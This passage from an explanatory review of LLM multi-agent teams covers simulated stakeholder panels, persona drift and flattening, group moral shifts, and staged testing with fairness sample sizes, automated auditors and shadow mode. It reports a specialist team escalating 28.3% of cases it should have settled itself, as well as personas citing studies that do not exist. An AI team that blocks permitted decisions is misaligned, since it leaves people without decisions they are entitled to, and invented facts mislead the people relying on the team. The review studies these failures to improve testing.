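Both panels chose the lottery by four votes to two, but the coalitions and arguments differed. In the first panel, the concerns were biased survival scores and taking a ventilator away from someone. In the second, the legal adviser argued that withdrawal could break UK law, and the nurse and the consequentialist stopped supporting it. Three of the four personas that sat on both panels changed their votes. The paper's abstract says all four changed position, but the disability-rights advocate voted for the lottery both times.

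A real committee could use such a record to see which arguments its own members leave out. The record is weaker evidence that the new members changed the votes, because Zohny ran each panel only once and the same six personas might vote differently on a second run. The personas also sometimes cited studies that don't exist, so a hospital would need a lawyer to check the claim that persuaded the nurse.

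### Do agents keep the priorities of their roles?

A stakeholder panel is useful only if the agent that speaks for patients keeps representing them. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, using three agents that planned appointments at an outpatient clinic. The intake agent's role stressed timely access, the provider agent's role stressed a manageable workload, and the scheduler's role stressed efficient use of the clinic. On a scale from 1 to 9, each agent rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time, and overtime.

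The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds. In one version they exchanged only scores, and in another they also exchanged justifications and objections. Boresta and colleagues compared both with a plain averaging rule that used no model and moved every score 35% of the way towards the team's average in each round.

To see whether the roles survived, they converted each agent's ratings into weights that add up to 1 and calculated

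RD = agent's weight on its own concern − average weight the other two agents give it.

If the intake agent gives waiting time a weight of 0.50 and the others give it 0.40 and 0.44, its RD is 0.08. A negative RD means an agent gives its own concern less weight than the other agents do. The table covers the three agents under four clinic conditions, giving 12 scores for each method.

| | Clearly positive | Unclear | Clearly negative |
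|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging scores | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging scores and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| After plain averaging | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The averaging rule was bound to pass because moving every score by the same proportion keeps the scores in the same order. Its result still shows that agents can move closer together while keeping the differences that justified having a panel. Discussion removed most of those differences without reliably bringing agreement. The spread between the agents' weights roughly doubled when the clinic faced high overtime.

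The agents also became less responsive to the clinic's circumstances. Before discussion, a rise in projected overtime made them rate overtime 2.5 points higher on average. After discussion, the same rise increased their ratings by 1.0 point if they had exchanged only scores and by 1.3 points if they had also argued.

The study ran its discussions only on Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, and had no human comparison. Real staff might also soften their priorities after hearing from colleagues. But compromise would bring priorities closer together, which doesn't explain why the provider agent gave overtime a lower priority than every other agent did.

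In a second experiment, agents chose between pairs of plans for an emergency department, and the order of the plans had a large effect. With Qwen3.5-27B, the patient and physician agents each chose the plan listed first 82% of the time, and the operations agent chose it 69% of the time. An agent that ignored the order would choose it about half the time. A manager who asked only once could mistake an effect of the order for the patients' view.

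Political personas drift too. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) staged debates between a Republican, a Democrat and an agent with no political persona, whose opinion represented the model's own leaning. With GPT-3.5, when that agent leaned to one side, the partisan on the other side moved towards it. When it had no leaning, both partisans moved towards the middle. The partisans drifted even when the third agent was absent. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the Republican agent moved towards the neutral position while the Democrat and neutral agents hardly moved. A ministry that simulated a debate this way might conclude that its opponents were open to persuasion, when the agents had only drifted towards the model's own leaning.

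### Simulated citizens compared with real ones

Those political debates used older models, but newer ones also get public opinion wrong. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 640 Korean personas eight two-option policy questions from national surveys. The table shows five of the questions, with GPT-6-sol playing the personas.

| Preferred option | Personas | Real respondents |
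|---|---|---|
| Protecting the environment over economic growth | 90% | 68% |
| Stronger penalties over voluntary environmental efforts | 43% | 54% |
| Flexible work over higher parental-leave pay | 100% | 61% |
| Tax breaks over cash for families | 11% | 56% |
| Easier home loans over special housing provisions for young families | 98% | 53% |

The average gap across demographic groups was 29 percentage points. The personas also did poorly at predicting which groups would be more supportive. In 110 comparisons between groups, they got the direction right in 49, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10. This is a serious failure for policy work because officials often want to know who will object.

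The average gap across the eight questions was 41 points with no persona and 30 with a persona that gave age, sex, education and region. A full life story did not narrow it further (31 points). The other five models did no better at predicting the direction of group differences.

The personas were also too alike. When Jang and colleagues used the original survey questions, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers 4% to 8% of the time. Two personas matched on the same traits did so 46% to 47% of the time.

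Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people across 16 identities. On almost every measure, the models' answers varied less than those of real group members, a loss of variety they call flattening. In 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions.

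Wang and colleagues also asked people to answer as members of groups they did not belong to. The models' answers often resembled these imitations more than members' own answers. When asked what life is like in America, personas with impaired vision were closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons, non-binary personas in 16 and white personas in 23. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 related the question to the disability by mentioning that it could not see images of crowds at the border.

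The researchers trace both problems to training. Writers rarely state their identity in a text, so a passage that mentions blind people may well come from a sighted writer. Training also rewards the most likely wording, which favours a group's most typical answer. Replacing the label "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name typical of that group often brought the model's answers closer to those of the group's members. Making the model's output more random produced gibberish before the answers became as varied as people's.

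This weakens the argument that simulation can include absent voices. Officials are most likely to simulate people who are hard to reach, and they have few real answers from those people to compare with the simulation. If the aim is only to collect a wide range of ideas, demographic labels may be unnecessary. In Wang and colleagues' tests, personas with random hobbies and habits usually produced the most variety.

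### Changing sides without being persuaded

A simulated debate can look like good deliberation even when the agents barely influence each other. Jang and colleagues ran debates with three agents on each side. Over three rounds, 35% to 50% of the agents changed sides, and two judge models rated the exchanges as respectful and increasingly responsive.

The researchers then repeated the debates but let each agent see only its own earlier messages. In five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same split as before. On six of seven questions, whether a group started evenly split or unanimous on either side also made little difference. The agents had mostly drifted toward the positions their model tends to take. Adding one line that restated an agent's original position sharply reduced the number of changes, so a developer can make a simulated public look open-minded or stubborn by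 editing the prompt.

Simulated groups also converge more than human ones. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 2,788 Americans discussing 107 controversial topics in groups of four. They then gave agents each person's background, starting opinion and first post, and let the agents continue the discussion. On a six-point scale, the spread of private opinions within a group, measured by the standard deviation, fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among Llama 3.1 8B agents. One person began and ended the discussion certain that mainstream news organisations do a bad job, but the agent in that person's place moved to the opposite end of the scale.

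Chuang and colleagues link this to agents responding too strongly to their partners' opinions. Jang and colleagues' monologues suggest that agents may also drift to the middle by themselves. Because an agent with an extreme view will usually meet partners closer to the middle, this drift would look like giving way to them.

The hardest test used a real deliberation, in which a South Korean panel considered in 2017 whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each model, Jang and colleagues created 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey. These records included age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. The table gives the share in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

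| | First survey | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna agents | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash agents | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |
| Range across six models | 28.7–89.0% | 34.0–63.3% | 30.6–49.1% |

The real panel barely changed its opinion during the discussion and recommended resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority for stopping. When asked without a persona, the models stated the real outcome correctly. The agents were at some disadvantage because the real panel had three days with experts and moderators. But the sealed monologues came about as close to the real result as the debates did, so the simulated discussion added no clear benefit.

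### Groups accept more harm for the greater good

Discussion can also shift a team's moral judgment. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, on dilemmas such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Two or three copies of the same model discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment. The copies rated how acceptable the harmful act was on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of single agents.

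Groups found the acts more acceptable than single agents did, by 0.31 in log-odds. If a single agent has a 50% chance of giving a rating above some point on the rating scale, an increase of 0.31 raises that chance to about 58%. For dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, the increase was 0.594, which raises 50% to about 64%. For indirect harm, such as flipping a switch, ratings did not change significantly. Gemma 3 shifted the most, while GPT-4.1's shift was statistically significant only in groups of three.

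The shift means that adding copies of a model can change a moral verdict without adding any new person or fact to the discussion. The change isn't necessarily a mistake, because these dilemmas have no agreed answers. But a hospital that tested how one agent answers questions about withdrawing ventilators could not assume that a team would answer the same way.

Human groups shift in the same direction, but this similarity does not establish that the simulation is realistic. Earlier research attributes the human shift to greater attention to consequences, while the models showed several patterns, with some becoming more willing to break moral rules in general. The paper's account of these patterns is less well supported than the shift itself. The paper's combined results show groups becoming more impartial, but its figures for individual models show no significant increase and several decreases.

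The single agents also did not get six rounds to reconsider, so some of the shift may come from going over the question repeatedly, as in the sealed monologues. Not every panel will move this way, either. In ADEPT's second panel, which included a legal adviser, no member voted to withdraw ventilators.

### Institutions that pass decisions upward

Officials may also want to simulate how an organisation would handle a request. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) turned real aviation, transport and emergency reports into 600 scenarios, each with four wordings of a request. It tested whether eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small open models, would comply, refuse or escalate the decision to a higher authority.

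A single agent escalated 3.8% of the cases it should have settled itself. A team with separate specialists for policy, hidden harm and oversight, plus a final decision-maker, escalated 28.3% of them. The team was also less accurate overall, at 55.5% compared with 59.1%. It gave the same answer to all four wordings of a scenario 73% of the time, compared with 84% for the single agent.

The choice of specialists explains much of this caution. All three looked for reasons not to comply, and a single specialist's warning could outweigh the other two. Sheshanarayana and Magar also tried having one specialist consider all three concerns and advise the final decision-maker. In that setup, the average of their per-model results is an unnecessary escalation rate of about 16%, so roughly half of the increase occurred without dividing the concerns among several agents.

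The caution had some benefit. When the team did comply, it was correct about 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the single agent. But someone using such a team to predict a real agency's behavior could mistake the developer's choice of roles for a fact about the agency.

### Could better data fix the inaccuracy?

Most of these simulations gave a general-purpose model only a few facts about each person, and richer data can produce better results. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) cites a study that built agents from interviews with 1,052 people. The agents reproduced participants' answers to a major American survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if a person repeats 80% of their answers, an agent with that score would get about 68% right.

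Training on survey data can also help. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measured the share of answers that would have to change for a prediction to match the real results. On questions left out of training, this was 4.5% for its model and 5.6% for the national figure used as a prediction. The model therefore improved slightly on a number that officials may already have, but the questions came from survey families it had seen in training. Chuang and colleagues trained Llama on real discussions instead. The spread of private opinions then fell by 0.06, much closer to the human drop of 0.10 than before training.

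Giving agents political information may also help. The Shin-Kori agents, whose profiles included party membership, usually identified which of two groups was more supportive when the real difference exceeded five points. But their estimates of each group's support were off by 10 to 32 points on average, depending on the model.

The inaccuracy can therefore be partly fixed, but only with data from real people, which reduces the savings. A simulation that predicts survey answers well may still fail to predict how people would change their minds. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) cites earlier findings that simulated answers can match broad averages but vary too little and change with the wording of the prompt. Before trusting a simulated assembly, officials would need evidence that it reproduces the results of real ones,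 including which groups changed their views and in which direction.

### Why an accurate simulation still gives nobody a say

Even if a simulation had correctly predicted that 59% of the Shin-Kori panel would support the reactors, it would not have given the panel members a chance to question the experts, propose another option or reject the way the government framed the choice. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that officials may treat a simulated community's acceptance of a policy as the community's own. They may prefer the simulation because real participation is slower, more expensive and more likely to meet resistance, although a consultation is partly meant to reveal that resistance.

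Language models learn from what people write, but *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024) counts this as representing the public only in a very weak sense. The people who wrote the text did not choose the model as their representative, and they can't correct or replace it. A more accurate model would still leave open who gets to speak. Wang and colleagues note that disabled people have long had others speak for them. Many autistic people, for example, wanted acceptance and practical accommodations, while relatives and carers pressed for medical treatment.

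Defenders can reply that a simulated panel can be useful without replacing real participants. Many decisions never go to a public consultation, so the realistic alternative may be an official guessing alone. When there is a consultation, rehearsing it with simulated participants could reveal a confusing question or a missing option beforehand. Wang and colleagues accept that simulation can be reasonable for pilot studies, or when taking part would distress people. In Jang and colleagues' debates, the agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. The researchers had no data on whether real citizens would give the same reasons, but an official can judge an argument on its merits without knowing how many people hold it.

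There is a good case for using simulated stakeholders to find arguments, but it does not justify citing simulated support as public support or cancelling a consultation because the agents have already agreed. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes systems that group, translate or moderate what real citizens have said. These systems largely avoid the problem because they work from people's own statements, and those people can still object to the result.

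## What should be tested before deployment?

A hospital, school or ministry should test an agent team as a whole, because agents that do well separately can do badly together. The test cases should resemble the ones the institution handles. The institution should run cheap tests on stored cases first and tests that affect people last, so that a team with an obvious fault goes back to its developers before anyone relies on it.

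Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) recommend this gradual approach in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. The approach has four stages: simplified simulations, tests in a sealed-off copy of the real environment, a small pilot with extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. Each stage tests the assumptions of the previous one while mistakes are still fairly easy to contain. They call their methods a toolkit because the field has no mature standards yet. A test plan based on these stages could have seven steps.

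| Step | A good result rules out | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with one agent and with a vote at equal cost | Paying for discussion that adds nothing | Whether the team is fair or safe |
| Change only the person's group | A large direct response to the group | Bias in real records |
| Give a decisive fact to one agent only | Frequent loss of such facts | Weak or ambiguous clues |
| Vary personas, speaking order and models | Decisions that depend on arbitrary settings | Errors that all versions share |
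| Audit the messages | High rates of the failures audited | Failures nobody looked for |
| Run silently beside current practice | Breakdown on real records and workloads | How people respond to the advice |
| Run a controlled trial with users | Large common harms | Rare harms and later changes |

### Comparing the team with simpler alternatives

A team is worth using only if it beats a single agent and a simple majority vote that use the same amount of computing. Whether it does depends heavily on the task and the model. In their audit, Zhu and colleagues also compared the six team designs with a single agent across 24 combinations of model and question set. Although the single agent gave only one short answer, the teams scored lower in 70 of the 144 comparisons, higher in 57 and the same in 17. With Gemini 3 Flash, all six designs beat the single agent on the hardest written exam. With GPT-5.2,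 all six scored 5 to 10 points below it on questions about published research. Each score comes from about 100 questions, so many of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

Exam questions also leave out much of what a clinical agent has to do. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 75 tasks in which agents must search through real scans, tissue slides or patient databases. The best of six agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, passed 57.3% of them, and the next two each passed 50.7%. With one attempt per task, that five-task lead could easily be luck.

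Hospitals could still copy parts of the design. The agents had no web access and could not open the files containing the answers. Some tasks also combine several questions and require every answer to be right, which makes guessing nearly useless. An agent that guesses at ten yes-or-no questions gets them all right about once in a thousand attempts.

### Changing only the person's group

In a matched test, the tester gives the agent team the same case several times, changing only the patient's sex, race or income, or the pupil's name or background. Identical runs can differ, as *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* points out, so the tester also needs to run unchanged cases twice. If changing these details produces more differences in the output than a rerun does, or if the differences mostly favour one group, the details are affecting the team's output.

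When two test cases differ in one detail, that detail must not affect the right answer. A patient's sex can affect which drug is appropriate, so clinicians should check the pairs of cases before they are used. Essays are harder to match because dialect is part of the text. A writer can produce the same essay in two dialects, and teachers can confirm that both versions deserve the same mark.

Matched cases can miss bias that comes from the records. If doctors write shorter notes about poorer patients, an agent team may serve those patients worse even if it ignores their income. Testers need real cases from each group to find this bias.

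### How many cases a fairness test needs

Suppose a team refers about half of all patients for a treatment, and a hospital wants to be able to detect a gap of five percentage points between men and women. The number of separate patients it needs in each group is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the referral rate (0.5) and *d* is the gap (0.05). The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 for a significance level of 5%, which means that a perfectly fair team would fail the test 5% of the time. The value of *z*₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80%, which means that a team with a true gap of five points would fail it 80% of the time. The result is

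7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025 = 1,570 patients per group.

Detecting a 5-point gap requires 1,570 patients per group, and detecting a 2.5-point gap requires four times as many, or 6,280. A test with only 100 patients per group could reliably detect a gap of about 20 points but would miss most smaller ones.

Passing such a test doesn't prove that a team is fair. With 1,570 patients per group, the margin of error on the gap is about 3.5 points either way, so if the measured gap is 2 points, the true gap could be more than 5. Measures that count only some patients need larger groups. The true-positive rate, for example, counts only patients who would benefit from the treatment. If 30% would, comparing this rate between men and women takes about 5,200 patients per group.

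Matched cases reduce the number of runs needed because they remove most of the differences between patients. The hospital needs approximately 7.85 × *s* / *d*² pairs, where *s* is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different recommendations. If the team refers only the man in 10% of pairs and only the woman in 5%, the gap *d* is again five points and *s* is 0.15. About 470 pairs are then enough, which means 940 runs instead of 3,140. If the two versions got different results half the time, as unrelated patients would, matching would not reduce the number of runs.

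Running the same cases repeatedly is a poor substitute for adding new ones. If a tester runs each case *m* times, the results carry as much information as the total number of runs divided by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *r* measures how similar the repeated results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In an unmatched test, 157 cases run ten times each make 1,570 runs. If *r* is 0.5, they are worth only about 285 separate cases.

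Testing intersecting groups requires far more patients. Two sexes, four ethnic groups and three income bands make 24 groups, which would need 37,680 patients at 1,570 per group. Comparing 23 of these groups with the remaining one also gives 23 chances of a false alarm. A simple correction divides the 5% significance level by 23, which raises the requirement to about 3,050 patients per group, or about 73,000 in total.

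Few hospitals could collect that many suitable records. Matched cases make the test more practical because the tester can write the same case in all 24 versions, much as Omar and colleagues wrote each of their 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions. Testing more groups still takes more runs, but the number of original cases grows much less.

### Planted facts and arbitrary settings

A tester can check whether a team pools its information by giving a decisive fact to only one agent, as in HiddenBench, and following it through the messages, as in DelibTrace. The tester should also give each case to a single agent with all the facts, because if that agent fails too, the case may be too hard. The tester should replace the decisive fact with a harmless one, such as normal breathing tests in the lung-cancer case, and check that the recommendation changes.

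Some of the planted facts should be weak clues, since agents that share decisive evidence may still omit ambiguous evidence. Even if a team gets 60 such cases right in a row, its true failure rate could be nearly 5%.

Reid and colleagues also suggest harsher tests, such as giving agents contradictory goals or adding an agent that malfunctions. They recommend that the people who run these tests either work independently of the developers or get rewards for finding real faults, because developers have deadlines.

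A tester should also change settings that ought not to matter, such as the speaking order, the number of rounds and the wording of the prompts. The baseline is again how often identical runs disagree. If two identical runs disagree in 8% of cases and reversing the speaking order changes the recommendation in 20%, the order probably accounts for about 12 percentage points. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since three personas, four speaking orders, three models and two wordings make 72 versions. The tester can change one setting at a time and then try a random selection of combinations, in case two settings cause problems only in combination.

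Swapping models shows whether the agents share blind spots. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a tester shows the same unfamiliar kinds of fraud separately to each of a bank's five fraud-detection agents. If all five confidently approve the same ones, the extra four add little protection. A hospital could run the same test with rare diseases or misleading scans.

Simulations usually leave out some difficulties of real use. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for a less realistic simulation. Choosing the factor takes judgment, and the method doesn't work if the simulation produces no failures, because any multiple of zero is zero. After 300 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%, so the tester should multiply 1% rather than zero.

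### How far an automated auditor can be trusted

People can't read every message a busy team produces, so Zhu and colleagues used a model, Gemini 3 Flash, to audit them. To validate it, they sampled 20 flagged and 20 unflagged steps for each of the ten types of failure. Three medical experts judged each step without seeing the model's classification, and the majority view counted as correct. The experts rejected 48 of the 200 flags and found 6 failures among the 200 unflagged steps.

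From these results, Zhu and colleagues calculate an average sensitivity (the share of real failures that the auditor flags) of 96.5%. That figure doesn't apply to ordinary use, because they selected steps by the auditor's verdict so that half were flagged. The sample does estimate how often a flag is right (76%) and how often an unflagged step contains a failure (3%).

Suppose the auditor flags 5% of all steps. If both estimates hold, the true failure rate is

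0.05 × 0.76 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0665,

or about 6.7%. Although a quarter of the flags are wrong, the true rate is higher than the reported one, because the 3% applies to a much larger number of steps. The auditor would have caught only 0.038 / 0.0665 = 57% of the failures. If it flagged more than about 11% of steps, the false alarms would outnumber the misses, and the true rate would be lower than the reported one.

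The usual correction for an imperfect judge is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply to language models:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Specificity is the share of sound steps that the judge leaves unflagged, and Zhu and colleagues give an average of 80.8%. With their average sensitivity and specificity, a reported rate of 5% becomes (0.05 + 0.808 − 1) / (0.965 + 0.808 − 1), which is −18%. The formula is correct, but it needs a sensitivity and specificity that hold for ordinary steps. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends estimating both from items sampled in the same way as the data to be corrected.

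The results also differ a good deal between types of failure. The last column applies the first calculation to each type separately.

| Failure | Flags confirmed | Misses among unflagged steps | True rate if 5% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing specialists who don't fit | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 4.8% |
| Overruling a correct minority | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3.5% |
| Authority bias | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3.3% |
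| Giving no specialist reasoning | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3.0% |
| Ignoring contradictions | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Inventing a fact | 13 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 12.8% |

These estimates are too unstable to rank the failures, because one extra miss among 20 steps adds nearly five percentage points. Finding no misses in 20 steps is consistent with a miss rate as high as 14%, so the true rate for overruling a correct minority could be from about 3% to 17%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) handles the same problem by including this uncertainty in the final result, instead of treating a sample with no misses as proof of perfect sensitivity.

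We also cannot use the table to correct the audit's headline rates, such as the 5.11% of cases in which a team overruled a correct minority. The experts judged single steps, but the headline rates count a case if the auditor flagged it at any step, so every additional step is another chance for a false alarm. If the auditor wrongly flags 1.3% of sound steps, as in the 5% example, it will wrongly flag about 10% of sound eight-step cases.

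The experts often disagreed. Their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.63, but it was only 0.41 to 0.50 for the failures that matter most for false consensus: authority bias, overruled minorities and ignored contradictions. Better definitions of these failures might help more than a better auditor. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the models in the audited teams, so a tester should check whether it overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

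Other automated judges have both overcounted and undercounted what they were checking for. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), correcting a model's labels on 2,977 British police logs against human judgments lowered the estimated rate of every type of vulnerability. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which checked agents that handle transactions, missed about four-fifths of the defects. With such a judge, a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%, and the true rate can't be inferred from a reported rate of zero.

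An auditor can also be more accurate for one group of patients than another. If poorer patients tend to have shorter notes, and the auditor misses more failures in cases with short notes, it could hide a real difference in how well the team serves them. The tester should check the auditor's accuracy separately for each group and each version of the team, and have people review far more unflagged steps. Estimating a 3% miss rate to within one percentage point requires reviewing about 1,100 such steps.

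People should also read some complete transcripts without a list of failures to look for. Two clinical experts read 360 more of Zhu and colleagues' transcripts and found no new type of failure, which is reassuring only for the six designs studied.

### Running silently beside current practice

In silent running, often called shadow mode, the agent team works on real cases as they arrive, but the people making the decisions don't see its recommendations. It must receive only the information available at the time, even if notes are incomplete or test results are late. When the agent team and staff disagree, independent experts can review both recommendations without knowing which came from the agents. A school can have the agent team mark the same essays as teachers and keep its marks hidden. A ministry can seal a simulated panel's answers before a real consultation and compare them with the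 real responses afterwards.

This step can reveal missing records, slow responses and recommendations that make no sense in the local hospital. It is a weak test of fairness unless several institutions pool their cases. Suppose a tumour board discusses 20 patients a week, a fifth of them from a minority group. Detecting a gap of five percentage points between the groups, with rates near 50%, would take about 980 minority patients and 3,900 others, or nearly five years of the board's cases.

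Agreement with the staff also doesn't prove that the agents are right, since they may have picked up the biases in the staff's notes. Silent running can't show whether a doctor would spot a bad recommendation, because nobody acts on the recommendations.

### From a small pilot to a controlled trial

The next stage is a small pilot in which the recommendations can affect real decisions. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out DECIDE-AI, a checklist for reporting such studies in medicine. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones, which 151 experts from 18 countries helped to choose. The first items, as reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, cover the medical problem, current practice, the intended patients and users, and how the system fits into patients' care.

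DECIDE-AI treats both clinicians and patients as study participants, because the clinicians' experience affects how well the system works. Developers may change the system during the pilot if they do so safely and report it. A comparison group is optional, since such small studies can rarely establish whether a system improves care. Vasey and colleagues warn that following the checklist does not show that a study is well designed.

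A pilot can look safer than later use because staff watch the system more closely during the pilot. A controlled trial under ordinary conditions is therefore still necessary. It should randomly assign cases or staff to current practice, help from one agent, or help from the team. Without the single-agent group, the trial can't show whether the team was worth its extra cost.

Randomly assigning whole wards or classes prevents staff from carrying what they learn in one condition into the other, but it requires more participants. The formula for repeated runs gives the increase. With classes of 25 pupils and a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within a class, a trial needs 3.4 times as many pupils as one that assigns pupils individually.

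Researchers should also measure how well users catch mistakes. Reid and colleagues suggest timing how long a manager takes to trace a bad plan back to the single wrong number that caused it. For a tumour board, researchers could put a wrong cancer stage in an otherwise accurate summary of a past case, since planting errors in the care of current patients would be unethical.

Two further standards, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, apply to full trials. SPIRIT-AI covers the trial's plan, and CONSORT-AI covers its results, including how people worked with the system, what skills they needed and what went wrong (*Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*). CONSORT-AI adds 11 items to the general standard for randomised trials (*Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*).

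*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems. They include the model's version, its prompts and settings, the date researchers ran a closed model, and the agreement between the people who judged its output. No item covers a team's topology, speaking order or rule for combining answers, so researchers testing a team should add these. Many studies of single models already omit some of the information on the checklist. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* found, across 23 studies of kidney medicine, that researchers often left out details of the prompts and rarely addressed fairness.

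### When there is no correct answer

Gallifant and colleagues point out that medicine often has no single correct answer. The same is true of many essays and most policy choices. Testers can still rule out clear mistakes, such as a plan that uses more beds than the hospital has or cites a study that doesn't exist. To judge the remaining answers, several experts can independently write down which decisions they would accept and why, before they see the agent team's answer. The tester then counts how often the agent team's decisions fall outside the range the experts accepted.

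The experts' disagreement is useful because it shows where the patient has a real choice. If six out of ten experts would operate and four would wait, the team should present both options and explain what the choice depends on. If it recommends surgery in every run without mentioning waiting, the patient doesn't learn about that choice. Picking at random to match the 60/40 split would be no better, because two identical patients could then get different treatment for no reason.

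Testers can change one detail and check whether the team's decision changes, even if they don't know the correct decision. Nobody knows which of the simulated spine surgeons was right, but a line about the chair's self-esteem should not affect whether a patient has an immediate operation. Changing a relevant fact, such as how quickly the patient is getting worse, should affect the decision. A team that passes both tests may still have priorities that the public would reject, such as how it weighs age when allocating kidneys, and more test cases won't settle such moral questions.

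### When to test again

Reid and colleagues consider an agent effectively different once its prompt is reworded or it gets a new tool. The earlier experiments support this. Describing the chair's character differently changed how often the chair chose surgery, and the best team design depended on the model. A new model can also remove an old problem. Liu and colleagues found that the effect of combining tasks varied between models, and that Claude Opus 5.5 did no worse on combined tasks when it handed parts of them to other agents.

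For a small change, the tester can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases, comparing each case as well as the average score. If 6% of cases go from right to wrong and another 6% go from wrong to right, the average stays the same, but different patients now get the wrong recommendation. The tester should also repeat the full fairness test, because a shorter one would miss a new five-point gap between groups.

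Some test cases should stay hidden from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the prompts until the team passes them. If a supplier can update the model without notice, the hospital or school should rerun a small set of cases regularly. Reid and colleagues also advise rechecking the automated auditor against human reviewers whenever the tasks, the team's model, the way its agents are connected or the auditor's model changes. Otherwise, an apparent fall in failures may only mean that the auditor is missing more of them.

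## Which safeguards have been shown to work?

The safeguard with the best evidence so far is making agents exchange facts before they decide. It produced large gains for three models on hidden-profile tasks, in which relevant facts are split among the agents. Assigning an agent to dissent, combining different models and setting escalation rules each helped in some tests but did harm or added little in others. Nearly all of this evidence comes from benchmarks. Small studies with clinicians suggest that showing people more of the agents' work doesn't by itself make them better at judging it.

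### Independent answers and a structured exchange

The easiest safeguard is to have every agent commit to an answer before it reads anyone else's. This stops the first speaker from setting the direction and leaves a record of which agents later changed their answers to match others. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, a vote on those first answers often did about as well as debate. But answering independently doesn't give an agent facts it lacks. In HiddenBench, agents chose the right option only 8% to 22% of the time before discussion, depending on the model, so a vote at that point would usually have picked a wrong one.

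Li and colleagues, who built HiddenBench, therefore designed a short protocol with two stages:

1. Exchange (two rounds). Each agent shares one or two facts that matter for the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong.
2. Decide (one pass). Each agent summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then votes.

Nobody tells the agents that their information differs. In the village evacuation, an agent that had to say what might be wrong with East Town would have a reason to mention the fire near the tunnel.

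The table compares the protocol with ordinary discussion on 18 tasks. It also includes results for full disclosure, described earlier, and for a "secretary", an extra agent that summarises everything the others have shared.

| | Ordinary discussion | Secretary | Protocol | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 24.1% | 80.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 71.3% | 72.7% | 98.2% |
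| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.3% | – | 74.3% | – |

The secretary did little for GPT-4.1, probably because a summary can only repeat what somebody has already said.

The low starting scores on these 18 tasks probably exaggerate the gains. The protocol's gains would be about 18 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 35 for Flash-Lite, instead of 55 and 70, if measured from the models' full-benchmark scores of 55.0% and 39.4%. Those would still be large gains for a procedure that takes three messages per agent.

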